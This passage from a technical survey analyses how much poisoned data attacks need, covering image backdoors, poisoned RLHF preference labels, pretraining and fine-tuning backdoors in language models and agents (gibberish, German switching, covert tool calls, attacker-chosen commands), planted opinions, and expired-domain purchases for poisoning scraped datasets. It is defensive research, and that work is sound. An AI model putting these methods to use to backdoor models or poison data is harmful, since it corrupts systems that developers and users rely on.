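| Carlini and Terzis | same | backdoor, a small patch | 300 | 0.01% | 50% | no significant loss |

Some of these rates make the attacks look harder than they were. The face data set covers 1,283 people, with fewer than 500 pictures each on average. The 57 poisoned pictures all carry one person's name, and would make up roughly a tenth of that person's pictures. The attack with a single poisoned dog or fish was also easier because the part of the network being trained had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poisoned one. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, one poisoned picture no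 longer moved the decision boundary, because the network adjusted its earlier layers instead.

Carlini and Terzis also tried a dataset of 15 million captioned images. Fifteen poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time, half as often as three poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million. Both attacks poisoned one pair per million, but the less successful one used five times as many poisoned pairs, so neither the rate nor the count alone predicts success, though the two datasets differ in more than size.

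### The same attacks under equal conditions

Each of these teams chose its own network, training recipe and target pictures. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt four clean-label attacks in their original set-ups, where they worked 69% to 92% of the time, and then changed one condition after another. Two ordinary training practices, using a standard optimiser and randomly flipping and cropping the pictures, cut the success rate of the attack by Shafahi and colleagues from 92% to 51% and that of a second attack from 88% to 19%. When the target picture was mirrored, the first attack worked only 7% of the time. This matters for attacks involving physical objects, because a real vehicle never looks exactly like the one photograph the attacker prepared for.

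Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under the same conditions. They drew targets at random, let each pixel change by at most 8 steps out of 255, and averaged the results over 100 trials. In one version, the developer takes a network trained on clean data and fits only its last layer to 2,500 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker can either practise on that exact network or has to guess what it is. In the other version, the developer trains a whole network on CIFAR-10, with 500 of the pictures (1%) poisoned.

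| Attack | Original set-up: poisoned pictures | Original set-up: success | Last layer, network known | Last layer, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (*Poison Frogs!*) | 50 | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
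| Bullseye polytope | not rebuilt | not rebuilt | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not rebuilt | not rebuilt | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The team also held the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the training set. The attacks' success rates changed a lot, but in no consistent direction, so the team concluded that the poisoning rate is a poor basis for comparing attacks tested on different data sets.

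Witches' Brew and Bullseye polytope are the newest of the six attacks. Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time with the same 500 pictures with which four older attacks almost never succeeded, so the last column is not evidence that 500 pictures are too few. The test shows that published budgets apply to particular set-ups, and that the same budget can be far less effective in others.

### Image backdoors in 2026

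Attackers who also control the labels do much better. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, compared seven backdoors at three poisoning rates. Their own is sample-specific, with a small network computing a different, nearly invisible trigger for each picture. In all seven, the attacker alters pictures and relabels them to a chosen class but does not control training. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 for five of them. Clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% throughout.

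| Trigger | 250 pictures (0.5%) | 500 pictures (1%) | 2,500 pictures (5%) | 5%, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (2017) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Blended pattern (2017) | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% | 2.1% |
| Hidden sample-specific residue (2021) | 48.3% | 84.1% | 98.1% | 0.1% |
| Reduced colour depth (2022) | 5.1% | 12.8% | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| DSA (2026) | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |

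With 250 poisoned pictures, the crude patch of 2017 works every time, while two of the subtler triggers need ten times as many to become reliable. Seddik and Seddik's budget curve describes this trade-off between the number of pictures and how conspicuous they are. The clean-label backdoors succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with 500 pictures. Part of the gap comes from the limits on how visible the poison could be, but attacks are clearly much less effective when the attacker can't control the labels.

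The last column shows results after the developer fine-tunes the finished model on a small, trusted set, 2% of the size of the training data, a condition that most budgets leave out. Six of the seven backdoors mostly disappear, but DSA remains at 87.8% with 2,500 poisoned pictures and 60.2% with 250. The attacker's budget therefore depends on whether the developer cleans up the model afterwards. If the developer does, even 5% may not be enough for the older attacks.

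Tools that inspect a finished model for backdoors have the opposite weakness, in that they miss more backdoors when the attacker uses less poison. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested an existing detector and an improved version on four kinds of backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the existing detector caught 66% to 98% of the backdoors, depending on the kind, and the improved version caught 88% to 100%. Both did much worse at the low rates used in the main experiments, and the papers that introduced the older detectors had tested them at much higher rates. An attacker who can plant a working backdoor with less poison therefore saves effort and is also harder to catch.

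### Why general damage takes more poison

The analysis behind DSA helps explain why a backdoor needs so little. Take an input whose honest examples never carry the attacker's label. Let a be how common such inputs are among the clean samples, b how common they are among the poisoned ones, and r the poisoning rate. A model that fits its training data perfectly will give the attacker's label a probability of

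r·b / (r·b + (1 − r)·a)

Suppose the poisoned fraction r is 0.1%. If an input is equally common in the clean and poisoned data, the probability that a training example with that input is poisoned is also 0.1%, and the poison has almost no effect. If the input is 10,000 times rarer among clean samples, because it contains an odd patch, the probability is 91%. Backdoors work because they use inputs that are nearly absent from the clean data. An attack on a single test picture has a similar advantage, since only a few clean examples lie close to any one picture. An attacker who wants the model to fail everywhere has to compete with plentiful clean data, which requires poisoning a few percent of the training data.

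Simple models are somewhat easier for such an attacker to manipulate, because all their predictions depend on the same few weights and one extreme point can shift every prediction. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, measured this effect in logistic regression, a standard method that weighs an input's attributes to choose between two classes. Their attacker sees the clean training data and adds points equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of it. The attacker chooses only the attributes of the added points, whose labels are fixed in advance, half in each class.

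On a spam data set with 1,380 training messages, adding 69 poisoned points lowered test accuracy by 26 percentage points, and quadrupling the poison hardly lowered it further. In detecting forged banknotes, accuracy fell by 13 points at the lowest budget and 29 at the highest. On a set of radar returns with about 105 training samples, five poisoned samples lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and 21 lowered it by 9.9. In breast-cancer diagnosis, accuracy fell by 1.4 points at a 5% budget and 9.9 at 20%. Accuracy barely changed in predicting the direction of the stock market, but the clean model was right only 51% of the time.

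These losses may understate the damage possible within the budgets, because the search for poison stopped at locally good solutions. Moreira Costa and colleagues also used a solver to try to prove the maximum possible damage, but found it difficult to certify the best attack even with better bounds. They allowed attribute values that no real email or banknote could have, which favours the attacker.

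### Radar images, aerial pictures and object detectors

Experiments on military data are harder to translate into an attacker's budget. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed MSTAR, a set of radar images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and other targets. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) used eight of its classes to test what happens when an irrelevant part of the image reveals the vehicle type. When one altered feature revealed the type, the classifier scored 99.3% on test images altered in the same way and 92.7% on clean ones. When a class-dependent speckle covered the whole background, the scores were 99.9% and 82.2%. The poison left the vehicle in the centre untouched, so an analyst who checked only the target and its label would have found nothing wrong. The experiment measures the harm from a given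 manipulation but not how few poisoned images would be enough to cause it.

The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes backdoors in models that classify land use or outline buildings, roads and other surfaces in satellite and aerial images. One method, by Dräger and colleagues, filters the fine detail out of the trigger so that people can't see it in the poisoned image. This affects whether a human check would catch the poison, which neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned images measures.

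*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports that a poisoning rate of 5% is enough to plant effective backdoors in models that label every pixel of a street scene. Earlier work typically used 10% to 20%.

Results vary widely for object detectors, which must locate objects in an image as well as name them. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked the detector YOLO-v3 using an arrangement of objects as the trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success on a test video levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training samples were poisoned, and normal detection stayed stable. *BadDet+* (2026) tested existing methods on road signs and found that they could not make signs disappear from a detector's output at any poisoning rate tested unless the attacker also interfered with training. Making the detector misname signs worked on only two of the network designs, and only at poisoning rates above 50%.

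The 0.9% and 50% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the triggers, networks and aims differ, and *BadDet+* notes that the methods it compares define the poisoning rate differently. A buyer of a detector for drone footage can't assume that either figure applies to that system.

### Poisoned preference labels

Developers of chat models pay annotators to compare answers, usually for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, an annotator marks the better of two answers to a prompt. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

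Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who writes prompts containing a secret trigger word and always prefers the more harmful answer. They altered Anthropic's public set of roughly 42,500 comparisons. Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed about the same even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned.

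Corrupting the chat model itself took about ten times as much poisoned data. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived both stages only when around 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned. In the second stage, the chat model writes its own answers and the reward model grades them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label what the model learns from. Less poisoned data was enough if the developer trained for longer or the attacker targeted only one harmful topic, such as murder. Choosing the most harmful conversations to poison made little difference to the reward model. The attack also relies on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts in the second stage.

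An annotator who can't write prompts can poison the data only by flipping labels. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how few flips such an attacker needs. They started with an earlier attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer, a harmless stand-in for a worse aim, and looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect.

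The saving comes from redundancy. Suppose the reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of n fixed features. Each comparison then influences the weights only through the difference between the features of its two answers. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of flips lead to the same weights, and the attacker can pick the cheapest. Written out, the attacker minimises the total size of the changes z subject to

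Φz = Φz₀

where z₀ is the original set of flips and each column of Φ holds the feature differences for one comparison. A standard solver can handle this if it may flip labels fractionally, after which the attacker rounds the result.

On 160,800 comparisons, the method cut the original 8,040 flips by 20% to 30%, depending on the model. On 73,907 comparisons, it cut flips by 8% to 13%. On 3,820 comparisons, it did not reduce flips at all, because the models had more features than there were comparisons. Some of the reduction on the largest set weakened the attack. With about 30% fewer flips, the smallest model's answers grew by 27% instead of 55%, about half the original effect.

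Kusaka and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the number of flips, which few attack papers offer. In tests on synthetic data, their method used at most three or four times as many flips as the bound. The bound assumes that the features are fixed and that the attacker wants one exact reward function. As with the attacks on a chosen target classifier, an attacker who would accept a range of outcomes might need fewer flips.

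An attacker who can change only labels thus loses the main advantage of a backdoor, whose trigger places the poisoned examples where there is no clean data. Without a trigger, each false label conflicts with clean labels on similar inputs. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested both attacks on pictures of digits and clothing at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by at most 3.3 points. Label flipping visibly degraded the models, so an ordinary accuracy test could have revealed the attack. However, *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) argues that corrupted labels can be enough even for a backdoor.

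If annotators share the work equally, one annotator in twenty produces 5% of the labels, and one in two hundred produces 0.5%. Both preference experiments edited existing data sets, so neither could test whether a supervisor or a second annotator would have noticed the changes. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. A single dishonest annotator could then plant the trigger or reward the harmful answer, but not do both on the same comparison.

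## Experiments on language models

An attacker who needs to control even 0.1% of a language model's trillion training tokens has to supply a billion tokens, enough to fill about ten thousand books. Until 2025, researchers who attacked pretraining data measured their budgets as a share of that data. That year, an experiment on 72 models found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share.

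### Budgets as a share of pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They considered this realistic because they estimated that someone could poison up to 0.27% of one open pretraining set by tampering with Wikipedia alone. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned each model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on example answers and then training it to favour better answers over worse ones. The attacker had no influence on these steps.

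Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect in the finished chatbots. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Another made the model repeat the text of its prompt, which may be confidential. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more text than a hand-written attack on clean models did. The third attack needed no trigger and made models favour a chosen product or a false claim, such as California being larger than Texas. The fourth was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Its trigger often made the model produce incoherent text, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the model was less safe than a clean one.

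The researchers then repeatedly cut the budget for the gibberish attack by a factor of ten. A poisoning rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was still clearly effective. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned tokens or on their number.

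### 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents separately from their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

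The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so it is high for gibberish. They found that an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

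The attack never worked with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The table covers the runs with 20 tokens per parameter, and its rates are calculated from the average document length.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014%, failed | 0.0035%, worked |
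| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004%, failed | 0.001%, worked |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012%, failed | 0.0003%, worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006%, failed | 0.00016%, worked |

The attack failed on the smallest model at a poisoning rate of 0.0014% but succeeded on the largest at a rate almost nine times lower. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. At the 0.001% that Zhang and colleagues had found sufficient, the attacker would need about 1,550 such documents for the largest model's training run, and about 89,000 for a run on 15 trillion tokens. The two experiments agree well if one compares the number of poisoned tokens instead of the rate. The gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues became clearly effective between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens, and the attack of Souly and colleagues between 168,000 and 420,000.

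Souly and colleagues call the number of poisoned documents needed "near-constant", which is about the strongest claim their design can support. The number was above 100 in the smallest training set and at most 250 in the largest, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5 while the data grew 43-fold. This rules out growth with the square root of the data, which would have meant a factor of 6.6, but the experiments could not have detected growth with the fifth root. Such growth would matter little to an attacker, because the number would only slightly more than double between 260 billion and 15 trillion tokens.

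Model size and data size mostly grew together, which is a more serious complication. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and this may have offset the dilution by extra clean data. Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned already trained models on partly poisoned data and concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Souly and colleagues consider the two findings compatible, since a smaller share of poisoned data was enough to compromise their larger models. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore have stayed constant because two opposing effects happened to cancel when models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At a fixed model size, the pretraining runs from scratch varied the amount of data only fourfold, and only for the two smaller sizes. A developer who trains a small model on a hundred times more text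 than the 20-token rule recommends is well outside that range.

### One model, different mixtures

Souly and colleagues also ran tests on a single model, the public 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They resumed its pretraining from a released checkpoint at the halfway point, with poisoned samples mixed into the data. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German, a more specific change than a collapse into gibberish. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and runs that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates regardless of the poisoning rate.

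The amount of clean data before the poison made no difference either. Pythia's full pretraining consists of 143,000 batches, each a group of samples processed together for one parameter update. Souly and colleagues inserted fully poisoned batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean ones, with the same update size each time. In all three cases, the attack had a high success rate after four poisoned batches.

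Four full batches of 1,024 samples each is far more than 250 documents, and part of the reason may be that poisoned samples are less efficient when concentrated in the same batches. When a larger part of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a batch provides only one update however many poisoned samples it holds. This is hardly a problem for a real attacker, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web-scale training set will seldom share a batch.

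When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to find a pattern. In a test with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the attack's success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took much longer than the last.

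The same clean training made the backdoor harder to discover. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger, which a tester might notice by chance, but this quickly stopped. Poisoning early in training therefore makes the backdoor somewhat less reliable but harder to detect.

### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning sets are so much smaller that 250 samples may be a large share of one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples needed.

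They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with similar results. A backdoor that switched the answer to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The poisoned share needed for this success rate therefore fell from several percent in the smallest set to less than 0.1% in the largest.

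For this last experiment they also searched for a simple formula that fits the results. With N samples in the training set, m of them poisoned, they got

success rate ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^m)

As m grows, the exponent 0.9^m shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. To keep the success rate constant as N grows, m has to grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of N. By this formula, the attacker needs about five more poisoned samples when N rises from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution against extrapolating far from this formula, because many others would behave similarly over the range they tested.

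Ordinary training settings changed the number of poisoned samples an attack needed more than the amount of data did. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. When Souly and colleagues lowered it 16-fold on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Data order also mattered on Llama, where poison placed entirely at the start mostly failed because the clean samples that followed removed the backdoor. A figure like "250 documents" therefore depends on the training settings as well as the attack.

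Most of the clean data added in the Llama tests also did nothing to contradict the backdoor, because it consisted of harmless instructions and answers. Souly and colleagues always matched the number of refused harmful requests to the number of poisoned ones, so the clean examples most similar to the poison never outnumbered it. The tests show that a large amount of unrelated clean data offers little protection. Souly and colleagues did not test what would happen if a developer added a hundred times as many refusals.

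*SilentCall* (2026) reports an independent check with a more complicated behaviour, a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. There was no steady trend in success by the poisoned share of the data.

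This supports the count of poisoned examples as the better unit, although the clean data varied only fourfold. The agent backdoor needed at least ten times as many poisoned examples as the switch to German on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the count needed also depends on the behaviour and the training method. The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor tended not to stay hidden.

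### Harder behaviours and later training

A pretraining backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the developer's later training removes it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether later training would remove the backdoors from their 72 pretrained models. They ran a smaller simulation on the models with a backdoor that made them switch to German. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained these models to answer German questions in English. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such samples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with 100 or more, its success rate was below 30%. On Pythia, the simulated safety training reduced the success rate almost to zero.

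The evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed, partly because researchers have planted different backdoors at different stages. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and preference training, but their backdoor for harmful requests did not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted through safety training, especially in larger models, but they had planted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of poisoned data.

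*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed a backdoor from pretraining through to a finished agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program chosen by the attacker when the trigger appeared. The experiment pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 tries, measured after the last training stage and averaged over three runs.

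| Parameters | Trigger: a rare string of characters | Trigger: an ordinary file path with a company's name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Individual runs varied widely around these averages, from 24% to 84% for the file path trigger on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Still, both triggers show the same trend with model size, and differences in the amount of data cannot explain it here, because every model was trained on the same amount of clean text and of poison. On the largest model, a single try with the file path worked about half the time.

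The way the poison was written mattered more than model size. The figures in the table come from documents that state in ordinary prose, as a manual might, that the trigger calls for the command. At the same poisoning rate in the largest model, documents containing sample conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts when the trigger was the file path, and on almost none when it was the rare string. Someone who estimated the attacker's budget from the conversations alone would have concluded that the attack was nearly impossible.

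At the lowest rate, 0.0005%, the training set contained 2,500 poisoned documents with roughly 500,000 tokens. Slightly less poisoned text had reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In this experiment, with the rare string as trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries at each. The comparison is loose, because this backdoor had to survive three further stages of training, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs directly after pretraining. Still, the result is good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor. The amount of training data never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed for this harder behaviour would also stay constant as the data grows.

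### Why a constant count fits the Lethal Dose Conjecture

A constant count is compatible with the Lethal Dose Conjecture because the conjectured limit, about N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N, applies to the best possible defence, and ordinary training includes no defence. Suppose n, the number of clean samples the best learner needs, is 10,000. The conjectured limit is then on the order of 1,000 poisoned documents for a training set of 10 million and 20,000 for one of 200 million. An attack that succeeds with 250 documents in both cases is under both limits. Refuting the conjecture would require a training method that withstands every attack with many more than N/n poisoned samples.

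If the conjecture gives the right order of magnitude, the gap between how much poisoning a defence could tolerate and how much ordinary training tolerates widens as training sets grow. Extra clean data could then protect a model, but only with a training method that makes use of it. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data does this for small classifiers. For a large language model, it would mean training many weaker models on a fraction of the text each, and a vote is harder to define for free text than for a choice among ten classes. It is also unclear what n would be for a task like continuing a sentence sensibly after a nonsense word, so nobody can yet estimate the gap.

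### Attacks without a trigger

Without a trigger, the poison has to compete with honest text on the same subjects, and the amount of honest text grows with the training set. The poisoning rate therefore probably matters more for such attacks.

Halder and colleagues measured the effect of poison on general quality. They trained five sizes of model, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 9 billion to 40 billion tokens, with poisoned conversations that ended either in random text or in French. They then measured how much worse each model predicted clean text than an identical model trained without poison. The relative increase in perplexity followed

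increase ≈ C · r^a

where r is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training.

Halder and colleagues were puzzled that the exponent a was not a whole number. Poisoning at a small rate r should shift a model's parameters by an amount proportional to r. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the error, where a small shift raises the error only in proportion to the square of the shift. The damage should therefore grow as r², and they prove that it does whenever the error varies smoothly with the rate and training has reached its optimum.

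Their explanation for the discrepancy is that much of the useful information in language is in rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, but giving them full weight lets poison do more damage. In a simplified model that they solve exactly, the exponent a under the best compromise depends on how common extreme examples are and how much clean data there is. For one moderate setting, a is 0.5 when clean data is scarce and 1 when it is plentiful, so cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 or 100, respectively. The smooth theory predicts a factor of 10,000.

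Intuitively, the difference between 0.5 and 1 comes from how many clean samples contain each feature of the data. If only a few do, one poisoned sample can overwhelm the feature it touches, and the poisoning rate determines how many features are affected. If many do, every feature receives some poison, but the clean samples dilute it.

For real language models, the theory rests on assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not yet established. The measured exponent also changed during training and with model size, and they warn that the law may not hold at very small poisoning rates, which probably include those at which backdoors work. They also did not hold the number of poisoned tokens fixed while increasing the data, so their experiments test less directly than those of Souly and colleagues whether the poisoning rate or the absolute count matters. A buyer can conclude that general damage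 shrinks as the poisoned share falls, though more slowly than simple theory suggests.

To plant opinions in language models, Graf and colleagues wrote short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed these into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so a little more than half the time. The table shows the increase over this baseline in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning on clean instructions. The token counts are calculated from the rates and a training length of about 40 tokens per parameter.

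| Poisoned tokens | Rate | Parameters | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 0.001% | 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 104,000 | 0.001% | 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
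| 52 million | 0.1% | 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Graf and colleagues report these results by poisoning rate, but the number of poisoned tokens better predicts the results before fine-tuning. At a rate of 0.001%, the increase ranges from 3.0 to 11.2 points. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% received about the same number of poisoned tokens, and their preferences moved by similar amounts although the rates differ tenfold. Model size also differs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token count. It suggests that an opinion on a narrow subject can behave more like a backdoor than like general damage, perhaps because few unpoisoned documents compare the two companies directly.

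Fine-tuning removed most of the poison's effect. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in the large models was only one to three points, and chance may account for some of it because the test covered just three pairs of companies with 20 questions each. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that made the poison look like a conversation, the effect in the largest model vanished after fine-tuning.

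This is the opposite of the trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. One possible reason is that clean fine-tuning data never contains the backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor directly, whereas training on balanced, helpful answers may well correct a habit of favouring one company. Zhang and colleagues also planted opinions and still found a consistent bias after fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they used 100 million poisoned tokens. The effect of model size on vulnerability is therefore unsettled, and it may differ between backdoors and opinions.

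False medical claims in training data compete with a large body of accurate writing. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%, while its scores on standard medical tests matched those of an unpoisoned model. Generating the 2,000 poisoned articles with a language model cost $5.

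They estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars. This estimate increases the number of articles 20-fold along with the data, so it assumes that the attack's success depends on the articles' share of the training data. If success depended on the number of articles instead, the original 2,000 would be enough and would still cost 5 dollars. Both prices cover only writing the articles. The attacker would also have to get them into the training set, which would be much more work for 40,000 articles than for 2,000.

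## What it costs to control scraped web data

A few dollars' worth of poisoned text has no effect unless it gets into a training set. In 2022 and 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured what it takes to get poisoned data into training sets built from lists of web addresses and from snapshots of Wikipedia. In 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in a language model's training data.

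### Expired domains

LAION-5B lists about five billion captioned pictures. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes, and hosting them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so the publisher distributes only their addresses and captions. The pictures themselves stay on other people's websites. If the holder of a website's domain name stops paying the renewal fee, anyone can register the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. The captions don't change, because they are part of the list.

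Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten such data sets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and an expired domain as buyable if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) had it for sale. They left out names held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy. Then they ranked the buyable domains by pictures per dollar and worked out how much of each data set 1,000 dollars would buy.

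The table gives their results, including those for three data sets from 2023 that they added later. The number of pictures is the purchasable share multiplied by the size of the data set. The figures in the last three columns are minimums.

| Data set | Pictures | On expired domains | Share for 1,000 dollars | Pictures for 1,000 dollars | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |
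| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 | 3 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 | not given |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 | 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 | 5 |
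| LAION-5B, English part (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 | 7 |
| LAION-5B, other languages (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 | 4 |
| LAION-5B, no clear language (2022) | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 | 2 |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 | not given |
| MMC4 (2023) | 375 million | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 | not given |
| OBELISC (2023) | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 | not given |

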